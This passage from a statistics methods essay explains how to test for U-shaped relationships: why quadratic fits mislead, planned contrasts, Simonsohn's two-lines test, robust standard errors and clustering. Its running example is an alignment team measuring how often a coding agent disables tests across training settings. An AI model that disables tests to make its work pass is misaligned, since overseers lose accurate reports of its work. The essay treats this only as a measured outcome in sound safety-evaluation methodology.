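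**Oversight granularity.** If an agent's work has 240 steps and each check lasts two minutes, checking every step takes eight hours, every fourth step two hours, and every sixteenth step half an hour. A curve across these settings mixes the effect of more frequent checks with the effect of more review time. To control for this, the team can fix the total review time, say at two hours, which allows 30 seconds per check at every step, two minutes at every fourth step, or eight minutes at every sixteenth. The team should report both versions, because a company deciding how much to spend on review needs the one where total time varies, and a company deciding how to use a fixed staff needs the one where it is fixed.

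Tuning can also favor the middle setting. Researchers often adjust prompts and learning rates at one setting, typically a moderate one, and reuse them at the others. The moderate setting then does best partly because the prompts and learning rates were chosen for it. Giving each setting the same amount of tuning removes this advantage.

### Imposed and observed settings: the case of reasoning length

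Everything so far assumes that researchers impose the setting. When they only observe it, whatever determined the setting may also affect the outcome. One example is the claim that language models answer best after a moderate amount of reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an inverted U of accuracy against reasoning length as a consistent finding, but it doesn't separate studies that observed length from those that imposed it.

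Models write more on hard problems, and this alone can change the shape of the curve. In the invented numbers below, longer reasoning helps on both easy and hard questions.

| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of answers that are to easy questions | 80% | 80% | 20% |
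| Overall accuracy | 68% | 78% | 51% |

Anyone who sorted these answers by length would find an inverted U and might advise against long reasoning. Following that advice would lower accuracy on every question.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that extended reasoning makes models less accurate on puzzles that require them to track a changing state. It reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 78 percent of puzzles whose shortest solution was 10 moves and 34 percent of those whose shortest solution was 30. This shows that accuracy was lower on puzzles that required more moves, but not whether more reasoning on the same puzzle would help.

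Comparing several answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each question from two small models on two sets of math problems, and ranked the ten by length. Accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer in two of the four combinations of model and problem set, at the fourth-shortest in one, and at the shortest in the last, which therefore showed no inverted U. In the two that peaked at the second-shortest answer, the whole rising side is the gap between the shortest answer and the next one. Su and colleagues stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on the harder set averaged more than 6,000, so many of the longest answers were probably cut off. This may explain part of the falling side.

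Hassid and colleagues left unfinished answers out of their comparison and still found a large decline in accuracy as answers got longer. They drew 20 answers per question from each of four models. On three math competitions, one model's shortest answers were right 63.4 percent of the time on average, and its longest 28.9 percent. There was little sign that accuracy rose with length before it fell, since the shortest answer beat a randomly chosen one in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test. However, harder questions still needed longer reasoning than easier ones.

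The same-question comparison does not hold all other factors constant, although Su and colleagues say it does. A model that makes a mistake may detect a problem and keep trying. In that case the error causes the extra length, and shortening the answer would not make it correct.

To find out, researchers have to set the reasoning length themselves, and the results look more like a plateau than an inverted U. Without a limit, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes about 1,400 tokens on an average grade-school math problem. Token limits that cut its output nearly in half reduced its accuracy only slightly. A limit can only shorten reasoning, so it can't show whether extra reasoning does harm. Guo and colleagues instead prompted models to reason for longer, and accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points.

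Hassid and colleagues also trained models on the shortest, longest or randomly chosen reasoning for each problem. Training on short examples made the models briefer and more accurate, while training on long ones made them wordier without significantly improving accuracy. This is closer to an imposed setting, but short examples are more often correct, so the models may have benefited from the examples' correctness as well as their length.

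A cleaner experiment would test every question at several reasoning budgets in random order, some below and some above the model's usual length, and would make the model continue if it stopped early. It would count answers cut off by the budget separately, so that they are not mistaken for evidence of overthinking.

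## Why a quadratic fit cannot establish a U-shape

Most researchers who expect a U-shape fit a parabola to their results. They model the misbehavior rate y as a + bx + cx², where x is the setting, and estimate a, b and c by least squares. The slope of this curve is b + 2cx, so it turns at x = −b/(2c). If c is positive and statistically significant, and the turning point lies within the range of settings tested, they report a U-shape with its minimum at that point.

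A curve that never changes direction can pass both checks. Even so, this procedure, quadratic regression, is very common. Nelson and Simonsohn looked at about a dozen papers on U-shapes in economics and psychology, and all of them used it. Lind and Mehlum found seven articles published in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regression to identify a U-shape or an inverted U, and all seven fitted a squared term.

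### A significant c shows only that the curve bends

A significant c rules out a straight line but not a monotone curve. For example, if the slope goes from −10 to −1, c is positive even though misbehavior is still falling at the end.

Some papers claim a U-shape even though their fitted curve doesn't turn within the range of the data. *The association between personal interest and critical thinking* tested whether people reason best about a proposed bridge over the Strait of Messina when they have a moderate personal interest in it. The squared term was negative and significant (p = .020), but the fitted curve peaked at an interest score of about 20.3, above the range of scores in the study. Within that range the curve only rises, so it predicts the best reasoning from the most interested people. The paper still presents the result as consistent with an inverted U in which moderate interest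 is best.

Calculating −b/2c would catch this mistake, but three of the seven economics articles instead used the signs and significance of b and c to infer the shape.

### A turning point inside the range is not enough

Lind and Mehlum call even the full procedure "too weak", because a parabola fitted to a curve that bends without turning can still have a turning point. The slope of a parabola changes by the same amount, 2c, with every unit of x, so a parabola that flattens soon reverses instead of leveling off.

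This happens even in data without any noise. Take the settings 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and let y be the number of doublings, log₂(x), which is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outcome rises at every step. The best-fitting parabola is

y = −0.333 + 0.613x − 0.0215x²

and its peak is at 0.613 / (2 × 0.0215), or about 14.3. That is inside the range, so the usual procedure would report an inverted U. The steady fall from the first section (20, 17, 14, 11 and 8 percent) is this same example turned upside down and stretched, which is why its parabola had a false minimum at about depth 14.

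More runs make the problem worse. Suppose those five percentages are the true rates and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, as before. With five runs at each depth, the usual procedure would report a minimum inside the range about 38 percent of the time. That rises to about 79 percent with 20 runs at each depth and about 96 percent with 100. This happens because extra runs give a more precise estimate of the best-fitting parabola, which has a turn that the true curve doesn't have.

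A plateau produces a larger false turn. In this example, misbehavior falls steeply and then stays at 10 percent:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior (%) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fitted parabola (%) | 37.9 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 12.1 |

The fitted parabola, y = 37.9 − 17.6x + 2.5x², falls to about 6.7 percent near setting 3.5 and rises to 12.1 percent at setting 5. Treating the six rates as six data points gives a p-value of about .02 for c. Every setting from 2 upward has the same rate, but a team that trusted this fit would warn that going from 3.5 to 5 nearly doubles misbehavior.

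### Steep data in one place bend the curve in another

The false rise at setting 5 comes mostly from the data at setting 0. If misbehavior at setting 0 were 60 percent instead of 40, with the other rates unchanged, the fitted rise from the minimum to setting 5 would grow from 5.4 to 10.5 percentage points. If it were 20 percent, the rise would shrink to 0.6 points. Without settings 0 and 1, the fitted curve is flat, because the remaining rates are all 10 percent.

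Simonsohn described this mechanism in December 2025. Where many observations lie along a steep stretch, the fitted curve must also be steep to keep the total squared error small. It can then flatten to follow the next stretch of data, but a quadratic can't stay flat, so it reverses. The reversal misses a few points at the far end, which adds less squared error than missing the many points on the steep stretch would. This is an example of non-locality, meaning that the fitted value at one point depends on data far away from it. In *A review of spline function procedures in R*, Perperoglou, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2019) consider non-locality the most important drawback of fitting polynomials.

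A straight line is also the wrong model for a curved relationship, but fitting one does much less harm. As Simonsohn points out, the line's slope still estimates the average slope across the data. The coefficients of a fitted parabola have no comparable meaning when the true curve isn't a parabola.

### A study of AI use and creativity

Simonsohn's example was the paper on moderate AI use and creativity mentioned earlier, Huang's *Unlocking creativity with artificial intelligence* (2025). One of its three studies surveyed 188 pairs of creative workers and their supervisors. The workers rated how much they used AI in their jobs from 1 to 7, and a week later the supervisors rated the workers' creativity. Both the linear and the squared term were significant, and the fitted curve rose with AI use, then fell among the heaviest users.

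About 38 percent of the workers scored between 1 and 2 for AI use, and fewer than 10 percent were heavy users who scored between 6 and 7. Simonsohn first added a confidence band to the published curve. Even assuming the true curve was a parabola, the band was so wide at the upper end that creativity might well have kept rising with AI use. He then applied his two-lines test, which requires a significant slope on each side, and found no significant inverted U (p = .81).

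To find the source of the downturn, he refitted the parabola without the workers who scored between 1 and 2. The downturn disappeared, although every heavy user was still in the data. He also kept the real AI-use scores and replaced the creativity ratings with invented ones that always rose with AI use. He made three versions that differed in how steeply creativity rose between 1 and 2. The steepest version produced a false downturn among heavy users, but the least steep one did not.

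The result also depended on the covariates. According to the supplement to *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence*, adding the workers' trust in AI to the usual covariates gave p = .07 for the squared term, which the supplement still describes as an inverted U. With a different creativity rating as the outcome, the squared term had p = .004. This is better evidence that the relationship curves, but it still doesn't show that the relationship changes direction.

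When Simonsohn contacted Huang before publishing, Huang replied that quadratic regression is the mainstream way to test for U-shapes in the field, and pointed to a 2013 paper by an influential researcher as the benchmark. That is probably accurate, and it explains how the analysis got through peer review, but it doesn't answer the objection that a quadratic fit can't establish a U-shape.

The paper's two experiments, which Simonsohn's reanalysis did not cover, support its claim better than the survey does. In the larger one, 319 working adults had 15 minutes to come up with a business idea. Huang randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT at most once, four to six times, or at least nine times. Two judges gave the ideas average creativity scores of 2.62, 3.09 and 2.68, respectively. The middle group beat the low group (p = .003) and the high group (p = .01), and neither comparison relies on a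 parabola. Nine or more requests in 15 minutes leave little time to think, so the drop may have more to do with the deadline than with AI. Still, unlike the survey, the experiment measured the decline directly.

### False alarms, and U-shapes that the test misses

Simonsohn measured how often quadratic regression goes wrong by simulating data from many known curves, varying the noise, the distribution of x, and other factors. To give the method its best chance, he used Lind and Mehlum's test, a stricter version that checks the parabola's slope at both ends of the range. At the usual threshold, a valid test should report a U-shape in at most 5 percent of data sets that do not contain one. In some realistic scenarios, this test reported one in 100 percent of them. The curves it misclassified as an inverted U included the logarithm, which always rises.

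Simonsohn's journal article attributes these errors to the arbitrary assumption about the curve's form. The same assumption can also hide a real U-shape. In some of his scenarios, quadratic regression would fail to detect a true U even with an infinite sample. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior (%) | 12 | 6 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
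| Fitted parabola (%) | 9.1 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 24.9 |

Misbehavior falls by half between settings 0 and 1 and then rises at every step. But the best-fitting parabola has a quadratic coefficient, c, of exactly zero, so it is a straight line. The sharp initial drop bends the fit upward, the slowing rise afterward bends it downward, and the two effects cancel. More runs would not help, because they would only estimate the zero more precisely. A team that relied on the fit would choose setting 0 and get twice as much misbehavior as at setting 1.

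A better test sometimes supports the conclusion of an invalid one. A well-known 2005 economics paper, two of whose authors later won the Nobel prize, used a quadratic to argue that innovation is highest at moderate levels of competition. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners*, Gelman (2025) suspected that innovation only leveled off in the data and that the decline came from the shape of the parabola. He then obtained the data and fitted two smoothly joined straight lines, the second of which could rise, stay level or fall. *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) reports that the second slope was negative in all 4,000 simulation draws from the fitted model. Gelman concluded that the original paper was right about the shape but somewhat lucky to have found it with a quadratic. He still doubts that the paper's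 measure of innovation, patent counts, is a good one.

### Why diagnostic plots and a higher R² do not help

A careful analyst might notice a bad fit in a residual plot, the standard check, which shows the gap between each observation and the fitted curve. If the model is right, the gaps scatter randomly. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* (Chesnaye, van Diepen et al., 2024) advises investigating any visible pattern.

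A pattern in the residuals does show that the true curve is not a parabola. But real curves almost never are, as Simonsohn notes, so the plot tends to look slightly wrong whether or not there is a U-shape. The first section's U-shape (20, 15, 12, 14 and 18 percent) and its plateau (20, 15, 12, 12 and 12 percent) illustrate this. The table gives the residuals after fitting a parabola to each, with depth itself as x:

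| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shape | +2.1 | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.8 | −0.3 | 64% |
| Plateau | +2.0 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +1.5 | −0.2 | 77% |

These residuals do not show which curve turns upward. R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the fitted curve accounts for, is even less useful because it is higher for the plateau.

Adding the squared term raises R² compared with a straight line, which researchers often cite, but this shows only that a straight line fits badly, as it does for any strongly curved relationship. In the earlier example where misbehavior levels off at 10 percent, R² rises from 63 to 95 percent. A commenter on Gelman's first post fitted a parabola to the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. R² was 93 percent, the squared term was highly significant, and the parabola had a false peak at about 82.5.

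Researchers should always plot the raw data, which would make that mistake obvious. But when the data are noisy, they often can't tell a plateau from a slight rise by looking at a plot, and that is when people turn to a statistical test.

### When a parabola is appropriate

A quadratic is a reasonable model if there is good reason to expect that shape before seeing the data. It assumes that the effect of one more unit of the setting changes at a constant rate. Opposing mechanisms can produce this, for example if each extra subtask prevents 1 percentage point less misbehavior than the one before and the harm per extra subtask stays the same. But a theory that says only that benefits diminish and harms grow doesn't imply a parabola. Earlier measurements can also justify a quadratic. One formula for what happens when a model optimizes an imperfect reward, discussed later, is a parabola in the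 square root of the KL divergence. Even then, researchers have to show that the turn lies inside the tested range and that both slopes are statistically distinguishable from zero.

The other good use of a quadratic fit is to locate a minimum after separate evidence has established that it exists. Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its lowest point. The formula from the first section, 16/d + d, has its minimum of 8 percent at four subtasks, and the matching parabola there is 8 + 0.25(d − 4)². The two differ by less than 0.1 percentage points at three and five subtasks, but at 16 subtasks the formula gives 17 percent and the parabola gives 44 percent.

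Researchers should therefore fit the parabola only to settings near the minimum, on a scale where the curve is roughly symmetric. In the running example, the true rate is lowest at depth 4, but a parabola fitted to all five depths puts the minimum at 8.4. Measuring depth in doublings instead puts it at about 4.4.

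## Tests that look for a change of direction

The coding team can test for a U-shape without fitting a curve by comparing depth 1 with depth 4 and depth 16 with depth 4. It can claim a U-shape if misbehavior is significantly higher at both depth 1 and depth 16 than at depth 4. These comparisons are contrasts, the statistical term for planned comparisons between the average outcomes of chosen settings.

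### Two planned contrasts

The team tests each contrast here with a one-sided t-test, because it has predicted the direction. The t-value is the measured difference divided by its standard error. In the earlier examples, the standard deviation of 4 points was the variation in the true misbehavior rate from run to run. Measured rates vary slightly more, because the team tests each run on a limited number of tasks. With 500 tasks and a rate near 15 percent, this sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(4² + 1.6²), or about 4.3 points.

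With n runs at each depth, the standard error of a difference is 4.3 × √(2/n). Suppose the measured averages happen to equal the true rates of 20, 12 and 18 percent:

| Runs at each depth | Standard error | t for the fall (8 points) | t for the rise (6 points) | t required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.15 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.35 |

With eight runs at each depth, both contrasts are significant and the team can claim a U-shape. With two runs at each depth, neither contrast is significant, so the team has not shown a U-shape even though the measured averages are the same. The required t-value is higher with two runs per depth because six runs in total give only a rough estimate of the noise.

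Even the larger experiment doesn't show that the rise is at least 3 points, the smallest rise that matters to this team. To test that, the team would subtract 3 from the measured rise before dividing by the standard error, which gives a t-value of only 1.4.

Comparing each depth with the next would work badly. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, notes that neighboring groups have similar averages near the turning point of a real U, so these comparisons need a large sample. With eight runs at each depth, the t-value is 1.4 for the step from depth 2 to 4 and 0.9 for the step from 4 to 8.

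### Why both tests can use the 5 percent level

When any one positive result would support a claim, researchers who run several tests usually need a stricter threshold for each, because every test is another chance of a false alarm. The coding team needs both of its tests to be positive, so it can use the ordinary 5 percent level for each.

To see why, suppose misbehavior actually levels off after depth 4. The team can then claim a U-shape only if the test for a rise gives a false alarm, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring a significant fall as well can't make the false claim more likely. The same reasoning applies if there is a true rise but no true fall. If all three depths have the same rate, the team makes a false claim only when both tests give a false alarm, which happens about 1.2 percent of the time.

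This is the intersection-union principle. The null hypothesis is the union of "no fall" and "no rise", and the team rejects it only in the intersection, where both tests are significant.

The guarantee holds only if the team chose the middle setting before seeing the results. Suppose the true rate of misbehavior is high at depth 1 and the same at depths 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the team uses whichever of the three middle depths had the lowest measured rate, it will find a significant rise about 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014) describes the same problem in language research, where analysts had software try every possible breakpoint in a regression and keep the one that fitted best.

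A team that is unsure where the minimum lies can compare each end with the average of depths 2, 4 and 8. This is still a valid test for an interior minimum, because if both ends are above that average, at least one middle depth must be below both ends. In the running example, with eight runs at each of the five depths, the t-values are 3.6 and 2.5, slightly lower than before. But if the minimum is really at depth 2, with true rates of 20, 12, 15, 16 and 18 percent, the rise from depth 4 to depth 16 has a t-value of 1.4, while the rise from the middle average to depth 16 has a t-value of 2.1, which is significant.

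### Testing the slope at both ends of a fitted curve

Contrasts need several runs at the same setting. If every run has a different KL penalty, researchers have to fit lines or curves instead. Lind and Mehlum proposed the best-known test of this kind, based on a 1980 result by Sasabuchi. The test applies the intersection-union principle to the slopes of a fitted curve.

For a parabola y = a + bx + cx², the slope at x is b + 2cx. Let L and H be the lowest and highest settings. The data support a U-shape if both of these hold:

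(b + 2cL) / SE(L) < −t and (b + 2cH) / SE(H) > t

Here t is the one-sided critical value, and SE(x) is the standard error of the slope at x, which is the square root of var(b) + 4x·cov(b, c) + 4x²·var(c). The 2007 working paper has two errors that matter when programming the test. Its verbal rule requires a rejection at only one end, although its formula correctly requires rejections at both. The formula also uses the inverse of a covariance matrix where it should use the matrix itself.

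Lind and Mehlum's example is the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer. In data on 29 countries, the linear and squared terms had absolute t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, which researchers would normally report as strong support. The slope among the richest observations had a t-value of only 1.85 (p = .03). The inverted U was still significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the usual analysis suggests.

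Equivalently, researchers can check that a 90 percent confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely inside the range of the data. In the Kuznets example, the estimated peak was at a log income of 8.60 and the interval ran from 7.44 to 9.58, ending just below the top of the range. Lind and Mehlum computed this interval with Fieller's method, which is exact for ratios of normally distributed estimates. The more common delta method gave a narrower interval (7.73 to 9.47), but they consider that method reliable only in very large samples.

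All of this depends on the assumed form of the curve. In the running example, with depth measured in doublings and eight runs at each of five depths, the slopes at the two ends have t-values of 4.2 and 3.6. These are higher than the t-values from the contrasts because the parabola uses all 40 runs to estimate each slope. But if misbehavior falls steadily through 20, 17, 14, 11 and 8 percent and the team fits the parabola to depth itself rather than to doublings, the test will falsely indicate a U-shape about one time in nine with eight runs at each depth, and about half the time with 100.

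The test also works with other known curves that turn at most once, such as y = a + bx + c/x. The earlier formula for misbehavior, 16/d + c·d, is a special case of this curve. A team with good reason to expect this form could test its slope, b − c/x², at both ends, but otherwise it needs a test that assumes less.

### The two-lines test, step by step

The two-lines test assumes less about the curve's shape because its lines estimate only average slopes, and a curve that never rises can't have a positive average slope over any range. Deciding where to split the data is the difficult part.

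Nelson and Simonsohn's first version, published in 2014 on their blog, Data Colada, split the data at the turning point of a fitted parabola. When Simonsohn later compared several methods by simulation, this one had the least power. His replacement works as follows, according to his own code, *R/twolines.R*, last updated in December 2025:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve to the data.
2. Set aside the lowest and highest tenths of the observations, ordered by setting, and find the curve's lowest point among the rest.
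3. Mark as the flat region all settings in that middle part where the curve is within one standard error of its lowest point.
4. Split the data at the median of the flat region, fit a line to each side, and record the two t-values, t₁ and t₂, ignoring their signs.
5. Move the breakpoint to the quantile t₂/(t₁ + t₂) of the flat region.
6. Fit the two lines again, with standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Report a U-shape if the slopes have opposite signs and each has a two-sided p-value below .05.

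For an inverted U, the code looks for the highest point instead. It fits a parabola to choose which point to look for, but it doesn't use the parabola to test anything.

Step 5 is the Robin Hood adjustment, which moves data from the stronger line to the weaker one. Suppose t₁ is 6, t₂ is 2, and the flat region extends evenly from setting 3 to setting 7. The initial breakpoint is 5. The formula gives 2/8, or 0.25, so the breakpoint moves to setting 4, a quarter of the way through the region. The observations between 4 and 5 now help to estimate the rise, which is the weaker line. Both lines have to be significant, so strengthening the weaker one increases power.

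The test can support a U-shape as well as reject one. At Simonsohn's suggestion, the researcher Rogier Kievit ran it on two U-shapes he had found in his own data, and both were significant. In the 2005 data on competition and innovation that Gelman reanalyzed, the original version of the test also showed a clear decline (z = −3.75).

**Why the lines should not be forced to meet.** Although a true curve rarely has a sudden jump, forcing the two lines to join at the breakpoint lets the data on one side affect the slope on the other. Take the earlier example in which misbehavior falls from 40 to 20 to 10 percent at settings 0, 1 and 2 and stays at 10 percent through setting 5. If an analyst joins the lines at setting 3, the best fit falls to 5.6 percent there and then rises by 2.6 points per setting. The steep early data pull the joint below the plateau, so the second line slopes upward even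 though the data there are flat. In an interrupted regression, which doesn't require the lines to meet, the second slope is exactly zero.

Two joined lines fit this example perfectly if the breakpoint is at 1.5, so an analyst who let software find the best breakpoint would avoid the false rise. But real data are noisier, and real curves are rarely made of two straight lines. Searching for the best fit also brings back the problem of choosing the breakpoint from the results.

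Simonsohn found that fitting three lines instead of two, to allow for a U with a flat bottom, greatly reduces power, because each outer line then has fewer observations over a narrower range. If the settings are evenly spread, shortening each outer line from half the range to a third makes the standard error of its slope about 84 percent larger. Even if the middle third of the true curve is flat, so that each of the two lines includes part of the flat stretch, two lines give t-values about 36 percent higher than three.

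### Heller's counterexample and the repair

Shortly after Simonsohn posted the test in 2017, Yair Heller found a case in which its false-positive rate was about 20 percent. In that case, part of the curve was flat, and the data there were noisier than elsewhere. Gelman, who passed the example on to Simonsohn, described what happened in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017).

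Ordinary standard errors assume equal noise everywhere and average it across the data, so they understate the uncertainty of a slope in the noisy part. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which account for where the noise occurs. Location matters because noise near the ends of a line affects its slope far more than noise near the middle (Simonsohn, 2026, *Heterofriendly*).

Planned contrasts have the same weakness if they use one noise estimate for all settings. Suppose misbehavior is no higher at depth 16 than at depth 4, but the standard deviation between runs is 8 points at depth 16 and 2 points at depths 1 to 8. With eight runs at each depth and a pooled noise estimate, the team would falsely find a significant rise roughly 13 percent of the time. Unequal noise is likely in alignment experiments because a misbehavior rate close to zero can't vary much from run to run.

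In small experiments, it matters which formula for robust standard errors is used. Statistical software offers several, labeled HC0 to HC4. *Hyping Fisher* (Simonsohn, 2021) reran simulations from an economics paper in which HC1, Stata's default robust formula, had produced false-positive rates of up to 21 percent. Using HC3 instead largely removed the problem. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) compared the formulas in 3,280 test situations and also found the fewest excess false positives with HC3. In its regressions, which had at most 1,000 observations, HC1 did worse on average than ordinary standard errors.

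For a contrast between two depths, HC3 estimates the noise at each depth separately and divides each variance by n − 1 instead of n. With eight runs at each depth, this reduces the t-values in the running example from 3.7 and 2.8 to 3.5 and 2.6, which is a small loss for the protection against unequal noise.

The two-lines test still lacks a mathematical guarantee. It chooses the breakpoint from the same data it tests, so the intersection-union principle doesn't fully cover it. Dean Eckles, commenting on Gelman's post, noted that Simonsohn's paper supported the test with heuristic arguments and simulations but didn't sketch a proof. Heller's example shows how simulations can miss a problem, although applying the repair didn't require a proof. The journal published a correction to the article, *Corrigendum* (2019), which is worth reading with the original.

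### Why five settings are too few for the two-lines test

With equal numbers of runs at depths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, excluding the lowest and highest tenths of the data leaves only depths 2, 4 and 8 as possible breakpoints. The Robin Hood adjustment can therefore only leave the breakpoint where it is or move it to another depth.

If the breakpoint is depth 4 and the team measures depth in doublings, the two-lines test is almost the same as the planned contrasts. Simonsohn's code includes the breakpoint in both lines, so each line covers three evenly spaced depths and its slope depends only on the averages at its two ends. With equal noise, the t-values are again 3.7 and 2.8. If the breakpoint is depth 8, the second line covers only depths 8 and 16, and its t-value is 1.9. If the breakpoint is depth 2, the t-value for the rise is 1.6. Letting the data choose the breakpoint would therefore have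 no benefit, and the team would lose the guarantee that comes with fixing it in advance.

The test suits an experiment with many distinct settings, such as 60 runs that each use a different KL penalty. It also suits observational data in which the setting varies continuously.

### Alternatives that assume less about the curve

**Testing for extra bumps.** Kostyshak's method uses two tests. The first test's null hypothesis is that the curve has no peak and at most one valley, which covers both U-shapes and monotone curves. The test finds the least smoothing that makes a flexible fit meet this description, then uses simulated data to judge whether that amount is larger than chance would explain if the null hypothesis were true. The second test does the same with the null hypothesis that the curve is monotone. If the first test doesn't reject and the second does, the data are consistent with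 a U-shape and not with a monotone curve. If neither rejects, the sample may be too small to detect a U-shape.

The original test can mistake a plateau for a change of direction, and a plateau is the main alternative that an alignment team needs to rule out. On a flat stretch, noise makes the fitted curve wiggle up and down, and removing the wiggles takes a lot of smoothing. *Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth* (Kostyshak, 2025) reports simulations in which the original test wrongly rejected a monotone curve with a flat stretch 50 percent of the time with 100 observations and 100 percent of the time with 10,000. A revised version first removes the parts of the curve where the slope may be zero, and its false rejection rate was 5 percent or less. It still needs a lot of data. For one curve that did change direction, it detected the change in 16 percent of samples of 100 and 78 percent of samples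 of 500.

Kostyshak's first test can reject a U-shape because of a small extra bump, as an answer on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange explains. The two-lines test checks only whether the curve mostly falls and then mostly rises, which is usually closer to what an alignment team wants to know.

**Confidence bands for the slope.** Researchers can also fit a smooth curve and draw a band around its slope that contains the entire true slope curve with 95 percent probability. If the whole band is below zero at one setting and above zero at a higher one, the curve falls and then rises. An ordinary confidence band covers each point separately with 95 percent probability, so an analyst who searches it for a rising stretch will find false ones too often. The software described in *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) can test whether the slope is ever above zero and whether it is ever below zero,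 but researchers also need to check that the fall comes first.

**Umbrella tests.** Mack and Wolfe's 1981 test uses the order of the results instead of their sizes, so one extreme run has little effect. To look for a minimum at depth 4, it counts the pairs of runs in which misbehavior is higher at the shallower depth, for depths up to 4, and at the deeper depth, for depths from 4 onward. But its null hypothesis is that misbehavior is the same at all depths, and a strong fall alone can be enough to reject that. If the true curve is the plateau from the first section (20, 15, 12, 12 and 12 percent), the test will be significant about half the time with eight runs at each depth, and nearly nine times in ten with 20. Researchers can avoid this by running a separate rank test for a trend on each side of a middle setting fixed in advance, and requiring both to be significant.

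**Bayesian versions.** Gelman has said that he doesn't find the framework of false-positive rates convincing. A Bayesian analysis instead estimates the probability that the U-shape is real. Researchers model the rate at each depth, draw thousands of sets of rates that are plausible given the data, and count how often the rate at depth 4 is lower than the rates at both ends. Gelman's reanalysis of the innovation data took a similar approach.

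In the running example, with eight runs at each of the three depths and no prior preference among rates, about 99.7 percent of the draws would form a U, and about 92 percent would also have a rise of at least 3 points. With two runs at each depth, about 90 percent of the draws would still form a U, although neither contrast is significant. The prior inflates this figure because it treats the three rates as unrelated, which gives a U-shape a one-in-three chance before any data come in and an exact plateau no chance. A fairer prior would put substantial weight on plateaus and other monotone curves, and the researchers should report how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

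### Thousands of test cases, but only a few runs

In each task the agent either disables a test or doesn't, so the raw data are yes-or-no outcomes. With two runs at each depth and 500 tasks per run, the team has 1,000 outcomes per depth. Treating these as independent would give the rise from 12 to 18 percent a t-value of about 3.8, instead of the correct 1.4. They aren't independent, because the chance events that shaped a trained model affect all of its outcomes. Statisticians call such a group of outcomes a cluster.

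More runs reduce the noise, but an analyst still has to account for the clusters. With eight runs at each depth, an analyst who ignores them will find a significant rise about 29 percent of the time even if misbehavior levels off at 12 percent.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one misbehavior rate for each run and apply the contrasts to those rates. If the team wants to analyze individual tasks, for example to adjust for their difficulty, it can use a model for binary outcomes with either a random effect for each run or standard errors clustered by run. Lind and Mehlum's test works with such models in large samples, which here means many runs, regardless of how many tasks each run includes.

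The standard two-lines software doesn't handle clusters. For example, *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences*, a study of single women in many countries, found that the importance women placed on a partner's intention to have children rose with age until 30 and then declined, with t-values of 8.5 and −5.0. The researchers noted that they couldn't combine the two-lines test with a multilevel model, so these figures don't account for which women came from the same country. In an alignment experiment, giving the software one row per run avoids this problem. The software's helper function, *Two-Line Interrupted Regression*, has an option for binary outcomes and lets users set the breakpoint themselves, but it also treats every row as independent.

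### Matching the test to the design

| Design | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five settings, several runs at each, middle setting fixed in advance | Two one-sided contrasts, both significant | Estimate the noise at each setting separately |
| The same, but the minimum could be at any of several middle settings | Compare each end with the average of the middle settings | Decide in advance which settings to average |
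| Many distinct settings, unknown curve | Two-lines test with HC3 standard errors | Simulations support it, but there is no general proof |
| Curve known from theory or earlier data | Lind and Mehlum's test of the slopes at both ends | A wrong curve can produce a false U-shape |
| Hundreds of runs, and extra bumps would matter | Kostyshak's revised test, or a confidence band for the whole slope | Low power in small samples |
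| A few ordered settings, with occasional extreme runs | A rank test for a trend on each side, both significant | An umbrella test alone can mistake a plateau for a U-shape |
| Good prior information about the possible curves | Bayesian probability of a U-shape | Give plateaus and other monotone curves enough prior weight |
| Many yes-or-no test cases in each run | One rate per run, then whichever test above fits the settings | Extra test cases do not replace extra runs |

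## How many runs are needed

Extra test cases can't make up for too few runs, so a team has to decide how many runs to do at each setting. The number depends mainly on how much results vary between runs and how small a rise in misbehavior the team wants to detect.

### What counts as one observation

When researchers apply a setting during training, each training run counts as one observation, even if they save and test several copies of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 saved models from 30 training runs, each saved at five points. Their data therefore provide 30 observations for judging how much runs differ.

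Two sources of noise affect the average rate at a setting. If a team does n runs and tests each on m prompts, the variance of the average is

[σ² + p(1 − p)/m] / n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true misbehavior rate across runs, and p is the average rate. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding runs shrinks both.

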